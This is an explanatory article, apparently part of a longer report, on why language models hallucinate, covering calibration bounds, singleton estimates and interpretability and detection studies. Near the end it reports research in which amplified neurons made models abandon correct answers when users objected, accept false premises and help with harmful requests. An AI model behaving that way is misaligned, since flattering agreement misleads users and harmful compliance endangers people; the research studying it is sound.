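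Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the model running out of facts it has learned reliably. When they asked for 400 words on a person's early life and another 400 on their personal life, 82.5% of the facts were correct. When they asked for both topics in each reply, at 200 words apiece, 85.4% were correct, although the total length was the same. A long answer on a narrow subject has to go beyond the facts that the training text supports well, while a short one can stick to them. An 800-word answer about *The Salt Orchard* would need many more facts than the model has learned.

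### When an error becomes context

Once the model has written "Nils Aaberg", it treats the name like any other part of the text. If the next sentence compares the film with the director's earlier work, the model will compute likely titles for Aaberg's earlier films, and any title it gives will be wrong for this film's real director.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Over 95% of replies began with "Yes" or "No" and explained the answer afterwards. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 wasn't prime, then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. In new conversations, GPT-4 recognised as false 87% of the false claims it had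 used to justify wrong answers, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

So a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of those false claims. In ordinary text, a writer who says that a number isn't prime goes on to give its factors, and the model did the same although there were no factors to give. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that tended to answer "No" would fail nearly all of those questions, and GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of all the questions correctly. It also had to give its first answer before doing any calculation, which makes these questions unusually hard.

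Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that didn't depend on what the models already knew. They gave them a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, adding one number per turn. They then rewrote the earlier turns to contain different shares of wrong answers. Even very large models were less accurate at the 100th turn when their history contained more errors. Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which work through a problem before they answer, didn't show the effect. The experiment shows that a model's past errors can cause new ones, though adding numbers isn't much like writing about films.

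The newest evidence on factual prose comes from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint on open models with up to 32 billion weights. When Chakrabarti compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, a claim was more likely to lack support if the claim before it did. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest one compared, which had 8 billion weights. The pattern held in an analysis of only the responses that mixed true and false claims, which was meant to rule out the explanation that some topics are harder than others.

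Chakrabarti's figures don't support his general conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. As the models grew, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to about 50%. The ratio rose because the first chance fell proportionally more than the second.

Zhao and colleagues found a weak correlation (about 0.1) between one error and the next in GPT-4o's biographies, and none between errors further apart. When about 9% of facts are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means an error rate of roughly 18% just after an error and 8% after a correct fact, so the risk roughly doubles, but only for the next fact.

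Zhao and colleagues also tested directly whether one false detail leads to more. They inserted false details into the first sentence of a biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let GPT-4o continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the rest of the biography didn't get worse. But little else in a biography depends on the exact day someone was born. Later sentences could build much more on a wrong director or a scene that isn't in the film, and this experiment doesn't show how often they do.

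### Is it only autocomplete?

The loop that produces a language model's errors also produces true statements wherever the training text supports them, so calling the model "only autocomplete" describes the loop fairly but doesn't explain the errors. After "*The Godfather*, directed by", nearly all the probability goes to Francis Ford Coppola because a great many texts agree on the name. For *The Salt Orchard*, the model has less text to draw on, so the probability spreads over several names and the software picks one anyway.

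"Autocomplete" also covers programs of very different quality. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "she" and "he" are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A modern model uses the whole sentence and rarely makes that mistake.

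In the same preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one word at a time is statistically no more significant for a model than for a person, who also speaks one word at a time. They attribute errors to training, which fits the model to the patterns of text regardless of the order in which it produces words. The director example supports this view, since Aaberg would be no more likely to have made the film if the software had produced the whole review at once. They also prove a minimum error rate for facts that appear only once in the training data. Writing words in order can still add errors, as when GPT-4 gave false factors to justify a "No" it had already written.

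## Would a model trained only on true text still invent facts?

Errors in the training data can't fully explain hallucination. In their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training text well will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. Some models never state a falsehood, such as one that responds to everything with "I don't know" or one that only recites sentences from error-free training text. The proof sets these models aside because they are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining trains a model to do.

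### Judging a text and writing one

Every plausible text of a given kind is either valid, and belongs to the set $V$, or contains at least one falsehood, and belongs to the set of errors, $E$. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a distribution $p$, which gives no probability to $E$, and the model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to $E$, which is how often a text the model writes contains a falsehood.

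Kalai and colleagues connect this rate to an easier task, which is to look at a finished text and decide whether it is valid. Half of the test items come from $p$, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from $E$. Any language model can act as the classifier, because it gives every text a probability. If that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. With $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") as the share of items the classifier gets wrong, the result is

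$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

Suppose that all text consists of statements of people's birthdays, and that writers mention 1,000 people equally often. There are then 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training data cover 800 of the people, and the model has the other 200 names from elsewhere. If the model is calibrated, it gives each of the 800 true statements it has learned a probability of 1/1,000. It also gives the statements about each of the other 200 people a total of 1/1,000, split evenly over 365 dates, or 1/365,000 per date. The classifier's threshold is 1/364,000, so it rejects every statement about those 200 people, including the true ones.

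| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, share of test items misclassified | 10% |
| $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | 20% |
| $\lvert V\rvert/\lvert E\rvert$ | 0.3% |
| $\delta$ | 0 |
| Lowest error rate the bound allows | 19.7% |
| The model's actual error rate | 19.9% |

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. The 200 missing people account for 20% of real text, but real text is only half of the test. Because the model is calibrated, it also puts 20% of its probability below the threshold. Very little of that can go to true statements, since few of them are below the threshold and each gets at most $1/|E|$, so nearly all of it goes to falsehoods. The term $|V|/|E|$ accounts for the small part that goes to true statements. A classifier can also fail by accepting a falsehood. In that case, the model gives the falsehood a probability above $1/|E|$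 and writes it with that probability, which adds directly to the error rate.

The bound is useful only when there are many wrong answers for each right one. For a yes-or-no question, $|V|/|E|$ is so large that the formula gives no lower bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration gap small

If $T$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, then

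$$\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|.$$

$\delta$ is the gap between how often the model's texts are above the threshold and how often real texts are. In the birthday example, a model could avoid all errors by never mentioning the 200 people it lacks dates for and giving each of the 800 known statements a probability of 1/800. All of its text would then be above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so $\delta$ would be 20% and the floor would disappear.

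Pretraining penalises this model heavily. The first real document to mention one of the missing people would have a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. The calibration argument from the last section can also be stated exactly. If $s$ is a factor that scales all the probabilities above the threshold, with the whole distribution then rescaled to add up to one, $\delta$ is the size of the slope of the loss at $s = 1$:

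$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}.$$

When the loss is at a minimum, its slope is zero, and so is $\delta$. Calibration at a single threshold is also a weak requirement, because even a model with no knowledge would meet it by giving every plausible text the same probability.

The floor applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues say that an aligned model, one trained to behave as its developers intend, shouldn't hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense.

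### Estimating what the data leave out

To get a number from the bound, we need to know how often real text would mention facts that are missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in a 1953 paper on species frequencies. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20%.

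The reasoning is simple. Pick one of the 100 butterflies at random and treat it as the last one caught. The chance that its species doesn't appear among the other 99 is exactly the share of singletons, 20%. In symbols, if species $i$ has probability $q_i$ and the sample has $N$ members, the expected share of singletons and the expected chance of a new species are

$$\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N}.$$

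These differ by at most $1/N$.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the estimate to facts. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. No rule would let a model work this out from other text. If about half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should make up about half of the posts it writes of this kind. Their analysis did not include questions or the option to say "I don't know", and the Nature paper adds both.

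In the Nature version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. Some writers give that answer and others say they don't know. The training data contain no information about an answer they leave out, so the proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues treats that answer as if it were drawn after training. A classifier can then do no better than a coin toss on it, which makes half of those cases wrong. Multiplying that half by the factor of two gives the full share of unseen facts.

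With probability of at least 99%, the result is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that are singletons and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays, $|E_c|$ is 364. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model stays below a ceiling close to the singleton share. With a singleton share of 20%, the formulas give these figures:

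| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Floor, before subtracting $\delta$ | Ceiling for the best calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The paper's summary, that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts in this case, leaves out the deductions. This omission hardly matters with 100 million examples. With a million, the guarantee is much weaker because the formula includes a larger allowance for chance variation in the sample. This doesn't mean that a model with less data makes fewer mistakes.

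The calibrated model that achieves the ceiling in this theorem reproduces every answer in its training data, even those that appeared only once, and makes mistakes only on answers that never appeared. The theorem uses the singletons, which this model gets right, to estimate how many answers never appeared. Real models don't retain everything in their training data, so they can also be wrong about a date that appeared once.

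The 20% is a share of training examples, so a celebrity whose birthday appears 1,000 times counts 1,000 times. The floor is likewise calculated as if users ask about people as often as those people appear in the training data. Someone who asks only about obscure people would probably see a much higher error rate.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Suppose writers decline to give a person's birthday 40% of the time. The ceiling model then also declines 40% of the time, even for birthdays it has learned. For a birthday it hasn't seen, it guesses the other 60% of the time, and almost all of those guesses are wrong.

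### Capitals, obituaries and cast lists

Most countries' capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton share is close to zero and the theorem gives no lower bound on errors about them. This is consistent with how rarely models get capitals wrong. An ordinary person's dates of birth and death, by contrast, may appear only in a single obituary.

The cast of *The Salt Orchard*, the invented Norwegian film from the last section, falls in between. The lead actor might appear in a few reviews and a festival programme, while the actor who played the ferryman might appear on one database page or on none. Suppose the training data contain 10 million statements about who played which part in minor films, 30% of them are singletons, and each part has about 1,000 plausible actors. The floor is about 26%, minus $\delta$. Most of the errors would be in the small parts. A full cast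 list would be wrong more often, because one wrong name makes the whole answer an error.

Casting isn't entirely random, however. A director may often use the same actors, and a Norwegian film from 1974 mostly has Norwegian actors working at the time. A model can learn such patterns, which makes its guesses better than the theorem assumes. But if the patterns leave five equally likely actors for the role of the ferryman, the model will still be wrong four times out of five if it guesses.

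References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so most titles appear in several places, such as CVs, library catalogues and other people's bibliographies. Few titles should therefore be singletons, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce them, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the same weights must also store many other kinds of information. Film credits also publicise people's work, so an invented co-star in a well-documented film probably results more from how the network stores facts than from missing data.

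### Other causes of errors

A model can have all the information it needs and still be bad at a task. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 7. Models receive the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes it hard for them to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. The classification bound covers such cases too. If no setting of the weights lets a given kind of model judge well which counts are correct, no setting will let it produce correct counts reliably.

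The preprint lists three other causes:

- **Errors in the data.** Post-training reduces some of the mistakes that base models copy from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.
- **Unfamiliar questions.** A question may be very different from anything in training. The example is whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, which some models may get wrong.
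- **Computational hardness.** If someone asks a model to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, the answer exists, but no practical program can find it. "I don't know" is a valid response, so the model doesn't have to make anything up.

### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with true film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained very simple models, called bigram models, on 10,000 records at a time. A bigram model chooses each item based only on the one before it, so it can combine the actor from one record with the year from another and produce a false record.

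As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theory predicts a rise about twice as steep. But these models became less calibrated as the share of singletons grew, which lowers the minimum rate of false records that the theory predicts. Miao and Kearns used the formula as a guide and didn't strictly check whether it held for each model.

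The direction of the result supports the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of singletons. In a sample of fixed size, fewer singletons means more repeated records, which leaves the model with fewer films to mix up. That alone would reduce the number of false combinations.

They also fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on made-up biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when the data contained fewer singletons. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut T5-small's hallucination rate by about 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Current chatbots are closer in architecture to GPT-2, so the 40% reduction may not carry over to them. Repetition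 could also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

PNAS published this work in February 2026. The two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who knew the theory very well but weren't neutral about it.

Poor calibration doesn't always reduce hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeated the bigram experiment with a method that protects privacy by limiting how much any one training example can affect the model. This method also made the models less calibrated, but they hallucinated more. The bound gives the lowest error rate possible at a given level of calibration, and a badly calibrated model's error rate can be well above it.

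### The assumptions behind the floor

The theorem describes a simplified world. Most of the simplifications make the floor lower than the real error rate of a base model would be, but some work in the other direction:

| Assumption | Reality | Likely effect on hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| All training text is true | Training text contains errors | Raises it |
| Each fact has one wording | Writers state facts in many ways | Raises it |
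| Users ask what the training data discuss, equally often | Users ask other questions | Usually raises it |
| The world doesn't change (in Kalai and Vempala's version) | Facts go out of date | Raises it |
| Unseen facts follow no pattern | Some are partly predictable | Lowers it |
| The model is calibrated | Post-training changes its probabilities | Can lower it |

The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that training examples are independent draws, which they aren't. For instance, developers remove duplicates. If five copies of an obituary become one, its facts become singletons even though the amount of missing information hasn't changed. Counting singletons after duplicates are removed could therefore overstate how much the data leave out. The 20% in the birthday example is only an illustration, since Kalai and colleagues don't measure the singleton share of any real training set.

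The Nature paper describes the cause as next-word prediction, but its equations use only the probabilities of whole texts, so the floor doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala add that writing this way may still matter for computational reasons. An author could output a finished book one word at a time, but writing the book usually takes many drafts, so writing in a single pass may add further errors, like the false factors in the last section.

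### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion using computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't compute. Its core argument, a diagonal construction, starts with a numbered list of every possible model and one question for each. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong, whatever its design or training data. A fuller version of the argument shows that every model fails on infinitely many inputs.

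*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this theorem that models can't eliminate hallucination through their own reasoning, so they will always need help from retrieved documents or people.

The theorem is too weak to support much of that. Its proof constructs a set of correct answers to make the models fail, so we can learn little from it about the questions people ask. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't explain hallucinations on problems a model can solve, and naming a film's director is surely one of those.

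In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and Tian (2025) point out that an infinite set of inputs can still be extremely unlikely. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, and a model could fail on all of them without any user noticing. They prove that the probability of hallucination can become negligible with enough training data of good enough quality.

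That condition is hard to meet for rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, because new text keeps adding new rare items. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines this for tokens rather than facts. Its plots suggest that the share of tokens that appear only once shrinks more slowly in encyclopedia articles and stories than in programming problems. If facts behave similarly, collecting more text would reduce hallucination about minor films only slowly.

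*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes between showing that some hallucination must exist and showing how much. The diagonal argument shows only that some must exist, so a model that made one mistake in a trillion answers would be consistent with it. For calibrated base models, the singleton bound also shows how much there must be, and the rate is what matters to users.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. A program with a database of answered questions and a calculator could answer those questions and well-formed sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. This doesn't contradict the diagonal theorem, which requires a particular answer to every question and so counts "I don't know" as a failure. The counterexample works under the ordinary definition of hallucination, which requires a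 false statement. Kalai and Vempala likewise say, despite their title, that readers shouldn't take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

A lookup program proves that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but it is a poor substitute for a chatbot. It doesn't show how much usefulness a chatbot would have to lose to avoid hallucinating.

### Validity and breadth

A separate line of theory concerns what a generator has to give up to produce only valid text. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model the problem as a game. An adversary picks a language from a known list of candidates, which may be infinite, and reveals valid strings from it one by one. The generator wins if, after some point, every string it produces is valid and new. E. M. Gold had shown that a learner often can't work out which language the adversary picked. Kleinberg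 and Mullainathan prove that the generator can still win for any list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The method is cautious. Suppose the language is the even numbers and the generator has seen 8, 16 and 40. These numbers also fit "multiples of 4" and "multiples of 8". The generator can safely produce 24, which is valid under all three descriptions, but it avoids 6, which is valid under only one. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm arranges the candidate languages that fit the examples, each inside the one before, and draws from a small one. With enough candidates, the generator may always be able to move to a smaller language, so it may never produce much of what is valid.

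Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss is unavoidable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that it is for a large family of language models. Kalai and colleagues summarize this work in their preprint, writing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Researchers call the second outcome mode collapse.

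*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers a generator that may make mistakes at a fixed rate. For any rate above zero, a generator can handle some collections of languages at that rate but not at a lower one, however narrow its output. These collections must be too large to put in a numbered list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method would handle any such list of languages without errors. It is unclear whether human knowledge resembles these larger collections.

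These results concern what happens after unlimited examples from an adversary, and they don't provide an error rate for a chatbot. They do clarify what a model loses by abstaining. Refusing to name the actor who played the ferryman in *The Salt Orchard* avoids a likely falsehood, but refusing to name supporting actors in general also withholds many names the model has right. To withhold only the wrong names, the model would need some way to tell the names it has learned from those it is guessing.

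## Does the model have any sign that it does not know?

Language models have patterns of internal activity that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. Researchers can change whether a model answers by strengthening or weakening these patterns. But these signals miss many errors, and most of the evidence comes from fairly small models.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Anthropic studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, answers a question. The researchers broke the model's activity into *features*, patterns that respond to something a person can recognise, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced a particular token.

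Outside the chat format, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. Features for sport were pushing the model towards naming a sport in the chat too, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default in any chat, and "unknown name" features strengthen them.

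When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". On this account, the model declines unless something familiar turns the refusal off, so it doesn't have to detect a gap in its knowledge.

The researchers tested this by changing the strength of features while the model ran, which gives causal evidence rather than a correlation. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers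 conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, and these suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers weakened those features enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too.

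Recognising a name can therefore turn off the refusal even when the model lacks the facts to answer. This evidence comes from only one case study, but it would fit the invented film scenes well. *Good Will Hunting* is a very familiar title, and a model can recognise it without having learned what happens in every scene.

### Known and unknown films

Anthropic's work followed a larger experiment on open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They took 10,895 films and nearly 24,000 basketball players, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, and asked each model for details such as a film's director, release date and cast. They classed a film as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every detail wrong, and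 dropped the films in between. This sorting is rough, because a model can guess a film's genre without having learned anything about the film.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature they calculated a separation score:

$$s = (\text{share of known names that activate it}) - (\text{share of unknown names that activate it}).$$

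The researchers scored features that respond to known names by taking the share of known names that activated each feature and subtracting the share of unknown names that did. For features that respond to unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. A score of 1 would mean that a feature separated the two groups perfectly. To find a signal that wasn't specific to one subject, they took each feature's lowest score across films, players, cities and songs, and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. The best features were in the middle layers of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and the "unknown" feature to the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

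The causal tests used 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of them. Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

Ferrando and colleagues also found part of how the "unknown" feature works. Some of the network's attention heads, which move information from one token to another, retrieve facts from the last token of a name. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the feature reduced their attention even to familiar names, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve facts it had learned.

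Strengthening a model's "unknown" feature does not give it facts it lacks. When asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma said Berlin. It declined to answer when the feature was moderately strengthened. When the feature was strengthened further, Gemma called him a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset are basketball players.

The researchers found these features with an autoencoder trained on the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. This fits the Batkin example, in which the same network named a sport outside the chat format but declined to answer within it.

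A signal inside the network doesn't guarantee that the model will report it. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular film, player, city or song, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the entity features shifted these answers only a little.

The group also looked for signs of a coming error just before the model began its answer. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". This result is a correlation, so it does not show that the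 feature causes or prevents errors.

### Asking the same question ten times

Another method needs no access to the network's internals. If a model is guessing a director's name, it may give a different name each time it is asked. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure this variation to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens.

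The method has three steps. The software samples several answers to a question, ten in most of their tests. A language model or a similar tool then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. Finally, the software measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the simplest version of the measure is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

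$H$ is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. With ten answers, it reaches its maximum of 2.30 when every answer means something different.

Suppose we ask ten times who directed *The Salt Orchard*, the invented Norwegian film from earlier. Three answers name Nils Aaberg, three Kari Solvang, two Odd Myrvold, one Tor Engeset and one Liv Haugdal. The spread is

$$H = -(2 \times 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.50.$$

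That is high enough for a sensible threshold to flag the answer. But suppose a festival programme had wrongly credited the film's producer as its director, and dozens of websites had copied the mistake. The model might then name the producer all ten times.

| Film | Ten answers | $H$ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Godfather* | All name Francis Ford Coppola, in ten different wordings | 0 | 10 |
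| *The Salt Orchard* | Five names, given 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times | 1.50 | 3 at most |
| *The Salt Orchard*, after the copied mistake | All name the producer | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows why the grouping matters. If we counted each wording separately, the answers about *The Godfather* would have the maximum spread of 2.30, although they all agree. The last row shows a limitation of the method, which measures agreement between answers. A model that has learned a mistake can repeat it as consistently as a fact, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such errors.

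A temperature of 0 or a leading question can also hide a guess. At temperature 0, the replies would normally be identical, whatever the model had learned. If a model tends to agree that a film contains whatever scene the user mentions, it may agree in all ten replies and vary only in the details it makes up.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that didn't group answers by meaning. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, and the questions came from trivia, biology, web searches and simple mathematics. These scores count every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method can't detect. The researchers take its success as a sign that arbitrary guesses made up a large part of the models' errors at the time.

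The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions. The spread of its answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

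### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Sampling many answers takes a lot of time and computing power, especially for a long review with dozens of details. A *probe* is a small classifier that needs only one answer, because it reads the network's internal activity as that answer is generated. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token for the risk that it belongs to an invented name, date or reference.

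To get training examples, the researchers asked open models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check the names and dates using web search. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with three other models as a further check. On long answers from the 70B model, the simplest probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also added a small number of trainable weights to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, reached 0.71. On short trivia questions, the version with added weights reached 0.98.

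The probes would be less useful in practice than they appear from these scores. When set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones in the 70B model's long answers. If a film review contained 50 names and dates, 5 of them invented, the probe would flag about 3.6 of the invented details and 4.5 of the real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

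The labels contain errors too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test, researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia. The labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" when the probe's risk score rose too high. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider that too large a loss for practical use.

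An invented name is also easier to target than a false link between two real ones, such as one between Andrej Karpathy and the ImageNet paper. The *Megalopolis* trailer contained a similar error, crediting Roger Ebert with a phrase he had used about a different film. Obeso and colleagues list such errors as a limitation, although their probes sometimes flag whole phrases rather than single names.

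*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also scores tokens one by one but uses a small neural network as the probe, on the grounds that simpler probes miss complex patterns. Both papers provide only correlational evidence about the model itself, because a probe can find information in the model's activity that the model does not use when it writes.

### Are there hallucination neurons?

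Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for single neurons, the basic units of the network, that predict hallucinations. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, without declining. This design complements semantic entropy because it includes errors that a model repeats.

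They then trained a classifier that could use only a few neurons, typically less than 0.1% of the model's total. The table gives its percentage accuracy for three of the models and, in brackets, the accuracy with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
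| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |

The classifiers were trained only on general trivia, so the biomedical results show that the signal carries over to another subject, though less strongly. The results for invented medicines, in the last column, are less convincing. For the smaller Llama model, the selected neurons did worse than chance, and in Mistral 7B even randomly chosen neurons scored 80.9%. The model should decline to answer questions about invented medicines, so a classifier might score well here by distinguishing answers from refusals.

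Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Stronger activity generally made the models more compliant. They were more likely to accept a false premise (such as cats having feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and help with harmful requests. This is evidence that the neurons affect compliance, which may be relevant to chatbots that go along with a film scene the user has made up. It doesn't show that the neurons cause ordinary factual errors, and the researchers say that simply suppressing them isn't an effective remedy.

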